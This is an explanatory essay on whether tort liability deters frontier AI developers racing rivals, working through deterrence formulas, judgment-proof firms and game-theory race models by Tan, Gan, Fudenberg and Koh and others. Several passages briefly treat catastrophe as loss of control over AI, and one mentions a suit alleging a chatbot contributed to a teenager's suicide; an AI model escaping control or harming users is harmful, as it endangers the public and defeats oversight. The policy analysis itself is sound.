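# Liability incentives for AI developers racing rivals who would build anyway

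## How liability is meant to deter, and what a race changes

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue for money when someone harms them. These damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them is supposed to make risky businesses more careful. That deterrent may work less well on frontier AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. They compete for a prize that may be worth far more than they expect to lose in court, and each can say that if it held back, a rival would build the same system anyway.

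Few companies lead AI development. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them, several in close partnership with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Chinese laboratories compete with all of them. He cites reporting that AI spending by the large US technology companies will pass $700 billion this year. The United States still has little regulation that applies before a model's release, so tort law, which covers risky activities by default, provides much of the governance for now.

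### The basic account of deterrence

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁, and suppose the firm would owe damages of L if the accident happened. Expected liability is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. The firm gains by buying the precaution when

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

If L equals the whole harm and the firm would actually pay it, the firm's private calculation matches society's. Ramakrishnan's figures show how this works and where it fails. A developer with only $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns add the cost of each regime to the damages the firm should expect to pay.

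| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total if the firm could pay $200 billion | Total if it can pay only $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A firm that could pay in full would choose the comprehensive regime. The firm with $5 billion does best under the basic one, because bankruptcy caps its loss. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it has too few reachable assets to pay what it would owe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) credits the economist Steven Shavell with the general point that a party unable to pay in full will disregard any liability beyond its assets.

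### The rules that decide who pays

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Products liability, which covers defective goods, is often called strict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the injured buyer generally has to prove a defect and causation but not carelessness. Whether an AI model counts as a "product" is unsettled.

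The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing, and Ramakrishnan argues that this gives a nearly insolvent developer a reason to be careful that strict liability cannot. His own figures only partly support this. If courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, the $5 billion firm would spend $50 million to be free of liability, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic regime. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the firm would do better to risk liability, because complying would cost $200 million and remove an expected liability of at most $100 million.

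The victim must also prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In a negligence case, the careless part of that conduct must have made the difference. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the plaintiff must show that running the test would have prevented the injury. Courts often relax this burden when it would prevent a whole class of deserving plaintiffs from winning.

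When several firms are responsible for a harm, the law needs a rule for dividing the damages. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of them. Proportionate liability makes each pay only its own share. If two firms cause $100 million of harm and the one responsible for 70% of it is bankrupt, the other pays the full $100 million under joint and several liability. Under proportionate liability, it pays $30 million and the victim does not recover the remaining $70 million.

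### What a race changes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competition itself among the risks of AI, on the ground that developers racing for advantage are more likely to release unsafe systems. In terms of the formula, a race adds a cost to caution. Call the winner's prize V, the extra value a developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, and let q₀ and q₁ be its chances of winning without and with the precaution. It now gains from the precaution only when

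c + (q₀ − q₁) × V < (p₀ − p₁) × L

For the firm that could pay $200 billion in full, moving from the basic to the advanced regime costs $40 million more and saves $1 billion in expected damages. But if the prize were worth $100 billion (an invented figure) and the extra testing lowered the firm's chance of winning by one percentage point, the precaution would cost another $1 billion and no longer be worthwhile. The outcome depends on how long the delay is and how much being first is worth, which is why game theorists have built models of the timing.

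There is some reason to think that developers give the prize more weight than the penalty in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that firms which delay a release for testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue, and xAI at roughly 800 times its own. He argues that to a start-up quickly spending its cash, falling behind feels more threatening than a rare catastrophe. He had expected to find that lack of assets was the main problem but concluded that it was not. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. This is an appeal to intuition, and Trout works for a company that insures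 AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, but the formula gives the same result whenever V is large.

Competition rewards some kinds of safety. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so a firm that fixes this fault gains on its rivals, and Trout expects firms to spend heavily on such fixes. He worries about rare disasters that fall mostly on outsiders, because being careful about those wins no customers. His evidence of neglect is press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures researchers' preferences rather than firms' spending.

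Fear of the catastrophe itself may not deter firms much either, because some disasters would harm every competitor, whichever one caused them. A firm that expects to suffer the disaster even if it drops out faces the same loss whether it races or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that in a model of this situation, the size of the catastrophe deters no one, but a large enough private penalty on the racers restores deterrence. The paper concedes that nobody could collect the penalty after an existential disaster, but holds that it would still deter. That is hard to accept, because a firm that expects no working court afterwards has no reason to fear a judgment.

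According to the substitution argument, a developer's restraint would change little because a rival would release a similar model anyway. If a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous model, holding back removes only about a tenth of the danger to the public. But it removes all of the firm's own exposure to damages for that release, because courts normally hold whoever caused the harm liable. The argument can therefore weaken a firm's conscience, or its willingness to take more care than the law requires, without changing its expected liability. That liability falls only if courts accept "someone else would have done it" as an answer to the but-for test.

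The premise that rivals would build anyway is also open to doubt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no actor is certain to race to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and that restraint by one actor makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. It takes no position on what to do if an opponent will race regardless, which is the situation a developer claims to face when it argues that a rival would have built the same system.

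A developer's damages can also shrink when others share them. If models from four developers contributed to a harm and each pays a quarter, a precaution that reduces total expected damages by $1 billion saves the firm that buys it only $250 million. That is still well over the $40 million cost in the example above, so splitting the damages does not by itself end deterrence, but it leaves the firm much less to weigh against the prize.

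Finally, developers can move to places with weaker liability rules, foreign rivals may never face a court that can collect from them, and governments can shield firms that work for them. Harm from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is also difficult to trace back to a developer. Some of the damage done by racing has no legal remedy. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). In a hypothetical case, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and draw closer to the frontier, OpenAI takes less care under the added pressure, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. Weil thinks no court would hold Meta liable.

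### The reply that everyone slows down

The main counterargument is that a penalty falling equally on every rival slows all of them. A firm that pauses for testing loses its place only if the others keep going. If they face the same expected damages and pause too, q₀ and q₁ are nearly equal, so the prize drops out of the comparison and the original formula applies again, apart from the revenue each firm forgoes while it waits. This can happen without any agreement between the firms.

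Economic theory gives the reply some support. Trout reports that in the simplest models of accidents that injure outsiders, competition does not push care below the efficient level so long as liability applies. He also lists conditions under which competition can do so, including when safety research has a large up-front cost and also benefits rivals, and when other research pays better than safety research. Trout thinks frontier AI meets both of these conditions.

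The reply also depends on liability affecting rivals equally. A $20 billion judgment would hurt the largest technology companies but could bankrupt a start-up, so the same rule produces different expected liabilities. Firms also judge their own risks differently. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies that push hardest are those that believe, however irrationally, that their models are the safest. Liability slows the worried firms, which leaves the confident ones in front. The reply seems right for rivals who are solvent, within a court's reach and in rough agreement about the danger, and it weakens as any of those conditions fails.

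### How much tort law can do

Weil makes liability the centre of AI governance because he sees the core problem as an externality, in which developers take the gains from their systems while outsiders bear much of the risk. Governments can tax carbon emissions because every ton does about the same damage. With AI, there is reason to prefer damages to a tax, because nobody can say in advance how much risk a given training run adds, but when a system injures someone, the harm should often be traceable. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he adds that liability needs no prior agreement about how dangerous AI is. For catastrophes too large to pay for, he would have courts award punitive damages after near misses.

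Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Causal chains through an AI model are hard to prove, a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, and legal doctrine can take years or decades to form.

Part of the disagreement is over whether negligence covers the decision to build or release an AI system. Weil observes that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth making in a heavy vehicle. He expects courts to be as narrow with AI, asking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system, so he prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence has always been able to reach such decisions, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling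 that a drug company can breach its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. This matters in a race because the decision that causes the harm may be the decision to release now. In a pending suit, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long use of ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI moved up a 2024 launch to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

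In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan also argues that liability discourages developers from investigating their own risks. A company that tests for a danger and records the results creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which can help a plaintiff prove causation and obtain punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would not solve this, because the company would still have reason to avoid producing proof that its model can cause harm. Other industries have the same problem, but their regulators often force companies to test, whereas in AI most of the expertise is inside the developers. He also worries that a company that has caused a harm it cannot pay for, and so has little left to lose, may race faster in the hope of earning enough to recover. Legislatures could add penalties for failing to investigate, but he doubts these would be enough without regulators or independent experts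 empowered to check.

The two sides disagree less about racing than their headlines suggest. Weil accepts that arms-race dynamics may be a separate market failure, and suggests antitrust exemptions and international coordination to deal with them. He concedes that liability does not work well if near misses are unlikely, and that it starts to break down if governments nationalise AI. The two sides still disagree mainly about how many of the serious risks a solvent defendant could be held liable for.

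### What could settle it

Direct evidence is scarce. Many of the first American suits over chatbots concern suicides, and Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases over harm to teenagers, so there is no record yet of how frontier developers respond to large judgments. Game-theory models can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions about prizes and penalties, but not how big the real prize is. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can isolate one cause of risk-taking at a time, though their participants have far less at stake than a company's board. Court decisions establish which excuses the law accepts, but not whether any firm changed its plans as a result. The history of other hazardous industries does record what firms did when liability rose, but it is hard to separate the effect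 of liability from that of other changes in the same years. Companies' statements about their rivals are evidence of which arguments they find useful, and how they act when a rival moves first is better evidence of what drives them. Bills show which gaps legislators have tried to close, but there is no evidence of whether a bill works until it passes.

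## Game-theory models of a penalty set against a winner's prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Several teams, each with some level of skill, race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and no team knows even its own, all n teams choose s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the "enmity" between them. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.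 Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If enmity stays at 1 but each of the two teams learns its own skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. No team in this model pays damages, and a disaster is equally bad for every team, whichever one causes it.

### How a shared catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance scholar David Tan released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, adds a penalty for whoever causes the disaster. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy, the leader, spends I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the system fails and costs each player D, including the one that waited. Their expected payoffs are:

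Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

If each player believes the other will deploy as soon as it hesitates, it goes first once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan derives three thresholds for the value of the prize:

- The preemption threshold, I / ((1 − 2S)π), is the value above which a player would rather lead than follow.
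- The survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), is the value above which the leader expects to make a profit after counting its own loss in a catastrophe.
- The social threshold, (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π, is the value above which the two players gain in total.

This example uses invented figures, in billions of dollars: an investment of 100, a safety probability of 0.8, a catastrophe that costs each player 2,000, and no prize for the follower. The thresholds are then 125, 625 and 1,125. The table gives the expected payoffs at four values of the prize. If nobody deploys, both players get zero.

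| Value of the prize | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −420 | −400 | −820 |
| 300 | −260 | −400 | −660 |
| 800 | 140 | −400 | −260 |
| 1,300 | 540 | −400 | 140 |

At a prize of 300, a player loses 260 on average by deploying first and 400 by following, so a player who expects the rival to deploy will deploy first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises these losses to 3,860 and 4,000, but the player still deploys first because the difference is still 140.

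Tan calls the band between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, in this example by $250 million for every extra $1 billion of D. His paper gives the width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, but that has the wrong sign and should be survival minus preemption.

### What a penalty adds

Now let the leader alone pay a penalty P if its system fails. The follower pays nothing, so this term does not cancel, and the preemption threshold becomes

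(I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π)

With no follower share, the preemption threshold equals the social threshold when P = 2D. In the example, a penalty of 4,000 raises the preemption threshold from 125 to 1,125. If a court can collect only 500 from the firm, the threshold rises only to 250, and the firm will deploy at a point where the two players together expect to lose 700.

If victims could prove their case only one time in four, or if four firms split the damages equally, a penalty of 4,000 would deter only as much as one of 1,000, and the threshold would be 375. Tan accepts that nobody could put up 2D against a global catastrophe. He offers the rule as a target for severe but survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and argues that a smaller penalty still helps in proportion to its size.

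He also accepts that a firm might willingly pay a large penalty if coming second meant losing everything. His equations omit this loss from the follower's payoff, but one more term would add it. If a rival's success would cost the follower 1,000, perhaps through bankruptcy, the preemption threshold falls by 1,000, which brings it back to 125 with the penalty of 4,000.

Tan wants the leader to post the money before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. In his text, a firm that deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits the money whether or not anything goes wrong, but in his equation it pays only if the system fails. With a one-in-five chance of failure, the expected loss is five times as large under the text's version. A forfeited bond of 800 would therefore deter as much as a 4,000 penalty paid only on failure, and the firm with only 500 would wait until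 the prize reached 750 instead of 250.

The version in the text suits firms with limited assets better, and it does not require a court to survive the disaster. But nearly all of its deterrence depends on the certifier, because a firm can no longer lose the bond once it has a certificate. Ordinary tort liability is closer to the version in the equation, since a plaintiff can normally sue only after an injury.

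### When only one rival is liable

Tan's players are identical and face the same penalty. He describes them as sovereign agents, with the United States and China in mind, but no authority could fine either country. A race between a firm that courts can reach and one they cannot is a more realistic case for tort law, and the following extends his model to that case.

If the penalty of 500 applies to only one firm and the other numbers stay the same, the liable firm's preemption threshold is 250 and the other firm's stays at 125. The firm that liability cannot reach can therefore win. Its only reason to deploy as early as 125 would be fear that its rival would go first, but the liable firm will not go first below 250. If the unreachable firm knows this and the prize grows steadily, it does best to wait until just before 250.

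One-sided liability thus delays deployment by nearly as much as a rule that binds both firms with the same 500 cap, but it changes which firm wins. With a penalty of 4,000 on the liable firm, the other would have no reason to deploy below 625, where it would lose money, and could then deploy at any point up to 1,125.

The substitution argument is therefore only partly right. A liable developer may lose the race to a rival beyond the court's reach, but the technology could still arrive later than it would have without liability. If the rival wrongly thinks the liable developer is about to deploy, however, it will rush, and liability will change who wins without causing much delay.

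### Would the rival really deploy?

The cancellation result holds only if each player is certain that its rival will deploy if it waits. Tan defends this assumption by saying that he is modelling a race already under way. His comparison with nuclear deterrence shows that the result depends heavily on it. In a nuclear standoff, the side that waits survives, so its payoff is about zero and the cost of war does not cancel. With the figures above, the threshold for acting would then be 625 instead of 125.

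It is easy to fill in the cases between these two. Suppose that if one player waits, the rival deploys with probability ρ, and otherwise nobody does. (This simplification ignores the chance to deploy later.) With no follower share, the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)((1 − ρ)D + P)) / π

If the rival is 90% likely to deploy and there is no penalty, the threshold is 175, which is not far from 125. But the size of the catastrophe now matters, and raising D from 2,000 to 20,000 increases the threshold to 625. A shared catastrophe has some deterrent effect unless the rival is certain to deploy, and a small doubt about whether the rival will deploy matters more when the catastrophe is worse.

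The penalty must equal (1 + ρ)D to reach the social threshold, which is why it has to be twice D when the rival would certainly deploy (ρ = 1). In that case the firm disregards its own loss as well as the other player's, because it expects to suffer its own anyway, so the penalty must cover both. When the rival would certainly hold back (ρ = 0), a penalty of D is enough, which is ordinary compensation for the other player's loss. A penalty of 2D would be too high for a firm with no rival close behind, because it would delay deployment until the prize reached 1,625.

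Two papers on international competition dispute the claim that racing is always the better choice. That claim treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a payoff table in which racing always wins, then rejects that ranking of the payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

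Both descriptions fit the figures in the table, but at different values of the prize. Throughout the suicide region, the game is a trust dilemma. At 300, for example, a player does best to deploy if the rival will deploy and to wait if the rival will wait, since waiting then yields zero and deploying yields −260. Between 625 and 1,125, it is a prisoner's dilemma. At 800, deploying first is better whatever the rival does, although each player would lose 130 on average if both had an equal chance of being first. Tan places today's race inside the suicide region, though he offers no data on the size of the prize. If he is right, his payoffs imply that mutual assurance could stop the race.

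Liability would then also lower ρ, because a firm that knows its rival faces a large penalty has less reason to expect the rival to deploy. The firm's own fear of the catastrophe would again affect its decision. This is a more optimistic version of the reply that everyone slows down, and it requires each firm to know that the other is liable and able to pay.

### Overconfident firms and harm to outsiders

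Tan shows that when firms disagree about who is safer, a firm that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, worth D multiplied by the difference in safety probabilities. In the example, a firm that puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 80% and its rival's at 75% has a preemption threshold of zero. It would deploy even for a worthless prize, to stop the rival from deploying. A penalty of 500 raises its threshold only to 125. The liable firm in the one-sided case would also have a threshold of 125, eliminating the delay.

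A worse potential catastrophe makes such a firm race faster. This is the algebra behind the winner's curse that van der Merwe and colleagues describe. It is also why Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of an existential one, would slow the race by itself. Firms might raise their estimate of the catastrophe's harm, D, but that would leave the preemption threshold unchanged, or lower it for a firm that trusts its rival less. He thinks a warning shot would help mainly if it led governments to impose penalties or prize-sharing. It might also help by convincing each firm that the other will hold back, a possibility his model rules out by assumption.

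Harm to outsiders, unlike harm to the racers, appears in neither player's payoff, so there is nothing to cancel. In most accidents that reach a court, the victims are outsiders, and the developer can be physically unharmed. Suppose an accident costs outsiders 4,000 and the two racers nothing. The preemption threshold is again 125 and the social threshold 1,125, but a penalty of 4,000 is now full compensation. The special rule of 2D matters for disasters that would hurt the racers themselves. For other accidents, the model supports the ordinary tort rule that the injurer should pay for the whole harm.

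### Sharing the prize instead

Tan's other remedy works on the reward. If the follower receives part of the prize, being first is worth less. With a follower's share of 25%, the preemption threshold in the example rises from 125 to 250, the same as with a penalty capped at 500. Using both measures together raises it to 500. The share that reaches the social threshold is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

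which comes to 44% here. At an equal split, nobody has any reason to hurry. Tan suggests doing this through a "windfall clause", an arrangement that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 for spreading the profits of very powerful AI.

Prize-sharing avoids some of the weaknesses of liability. The winner pays only when things go well, so it can afford to pay and nobody has to prove what caused an accident. But the winner has to hand over nearly half of an enormous prize when it is hardest to compel, and a firm that is well ahead would have little reason to agree to share beforehand.

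It also does little to protect third parties. Once firms stop rushing, they decide by their own break-even point, which includes only the harm they would suffer. When all 4,000 of harm falls on third parties, a 44% share leaves that break-even point at 225, far below the social threshold of 1,125. Something like tort liability would still have to make up the difference.

### How much time and risk

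Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify these effects. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Five per cent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. In the main calibration, the first effect is larger.

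In this model, three labs compete for a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee a win. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Unlike in Tan's model, the hazard does not cancel out, because each lab's own research adds to the danger and slowing down removes that added danger. Each lab still slows down too little, because its speed endangers all three companies but it counts only its own loss.

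Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. The table gives the main cases. Its two approximate times were calculated from the paper's formula.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common-rule share, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 for one, about 20 for the others | 57% |
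| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| No reward for being early, labs still ignore rivals' losses | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The third case matters most for liability, although Gan does not describe it in those terms. It is roughly what would happen if every lab were fully liable for the damage its own research might do to the others, while the race for the prize went on. Risk falls by 42 percentage points to 33%, compared with a fall of 69 points under a common rule. So in this model liability removes much of the risk without changing the prize, though the remaining risk is still very high.

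The contest's share of the problem depends on whether one removes it before or after the other cause, which is that each lab counts only a third of its hazard. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. When Gan starts instead from a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%, and making each lab count its own hazard in full closes 80% of the gap by itself.

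One lab's restraint reduces risk more than the substitution argument implies, but much less than a common rule would. If one of the three drops to the common-rule share, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Near equal speeds, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business at stake and speed up if it is small. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so the finding that rivals slow down applies to a large cut by one lab under these assumptions.

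Mandatory safety work does not solve the problem of speed either. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and risk falls only to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, risk would be 4%. A negligence standard that required more safety research but did not address the speed of development might have a similar effect. Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety audits but lets the companies decide how fast to go.

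The oddest result is that open source would slow all three labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. One lab's extra research would bring everybody's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had sped up, and would add a third as much danger. Each lab would therefore weigh danger against delay at the same rate as under the common rule.

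Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what others publish. Gan's model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the harm someone could do with a published AI model. The result is better read as an explanation of why secrecy intensifies the race than as a case for releasing AI models.

These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the contest's reward for speed to produce that result, so the contest's large role is partly a consequence of this assumption.

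It also disappears at lower levels of danger. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses are enough to produce a full-speed race even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. If the surveys are closer to the truth, disregard for rivals' losses, which liability addresses, would explain more of the race than the prize does.

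### Models in which restraint holds

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan about the size of the hazard. In the model, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood increases with the gap.

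A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace and they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Between these cutoffs, either can happen. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.

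With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in between, at 0.9, where one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival will also slow down after catching up, the leader's slowing down puts both firms on a permanently safe path. If the rival will never slow down, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing straight away. It earns 0.3396 by advancing only as fast as safety does until the rival catches up, and then racing. That small loss from misplaced trust is enough to keep the race going.

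The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how waiting affects danger. In Tan's model, a player who waits doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. In the other model, danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses lowers the danger immediately, and the rival can't raise it again until it catches up. The other model seems more plausible for a developer with a clear lead, and Tan's for two developers that are level and about to release. Neither paper has evidence on which model fits the industry.

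This model also leaves out liability, but Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the losses to society. A penalty could therefore move a race from the range where racing is the only possible outcome to the range where pacing is also possible. The firms would still have to expect restraint from each other to reach that better outcome.

Each firm can deter the other from racing by threatening to race forever once the other breaks away. If the hazard is not too high, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. Secrecy weakens the threat because the rival responds too late to erase the lead. For example, if safety advances at half the top speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track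 what firms have built but not released.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what others do, so it can use knowledge only to judge how much safety it must give up. When firms can respond over time, they can also use knowledge to punish cheating. Tan finds that a firm has no need to rush if it can see that its rival is far from ready, but may rush to deploy an unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to finish.

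Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to be a net loss. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that staying out would not spare a firm the catastrophe, which is also the reason behind Tan's suicide region.

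But according to the same account, when one firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Accepting liability in advance, for instance by contract, might make such a commitment believable. In this model, giving each firm more resources can also reduce the risk when there are few competitors, because part of the money goes to safety. A penalty such as a large bond might therefore leave less for safety work by tying up a firm's capital, although the paper does not cover bonds.

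Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that neglects safety. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger, both tend to accelerate. When the danger outweighs the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan summarises this second case as one where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but he replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, when a rival's acceleration is not yet the default. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

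Most of these results thus depend on what the model assumes a rival will do if one firm waits, and more algebra cannot show whether that assumption is right. Experiments with human players can at least test how people behave when they are falling behind. The case for a penalty on the firm that causes the harm depends less on this assumption. In Tan's model, the penalty delays deployment even when the rival is certain to go ahead, provided that the firm could actually be made to pay.

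## Economic models of dividing one loss among several firms

The penalties in those models mostly fall on the one firm whose system fails. When several firms share the damages for one loss, each has less reason to prevent it. Law and economics scholars call this dilution of liability. *Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) gives a simple example in which any one of four bystanders could spare a victim an expected harm of $100 by spending $60. A bystander who would owe the full $100 would spend the money. If the four would split the damages, each would expect to owe $25, so none of them would spend the $60.

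Diluting liability can also be useful. Dillbary imagines campers near a $90 cabin who must each spend $40 to avoid starting a fire. Several fires would merge and do no more damage than one. With two campers, each would owe $45 for the cabin, which is more than the $40 cost of care, so both take care. If there were three, each would owe only $30 and none would take care. That is the better outcome, because care by all three would cost $120, more than the cabin is worth.

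The difference is how the precautions combine. In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, Landes and Posner (1980) distinguished "joint care", where every party should take precautions, from "alternative care", where only one should. The bystander example involves alternative care. Among AI developers, testing one's own model before release looks like joint care, while inventing a safety tool that everyone can copy is closer to alternative care.

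### Five firms and a $1 trillion loss

Suppose five firms together create a 1.0% chance of a $1 trillion loss. One firm can spend $500 million on a precaution that cuts the chance to 0.9%. This lowers society's expected loss by $1 billion, twice the cost of the precaution.

Under strict liability with five equal shares, the firm would owe $200 billion after a disaster. The precaution would reduce its expected liability by 0.1% of that, or $200 million, which is too little for the firm to take it. If the firm were liable for the whole loss, the expected saving would be $1 billion, and it would take the precaution. But if it had only $100 billion in assets, it could lose no more than that, whether it was liable for a fifth of the loss or all of it. The expected saving would then be $100 million, and the firm would not take the precaution.

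Now suppose all five firms face the same choice, each can pay its share, and each precaution cuts the risk by another 0.1 percentage points. If all of them buy, each spends $500 million and its expected damages fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. Every firm comes out $500 million ahead, but each would do even better if only the other four bought the precaution. A contract requiring all five to buy would solve this if the firms could check on each other.

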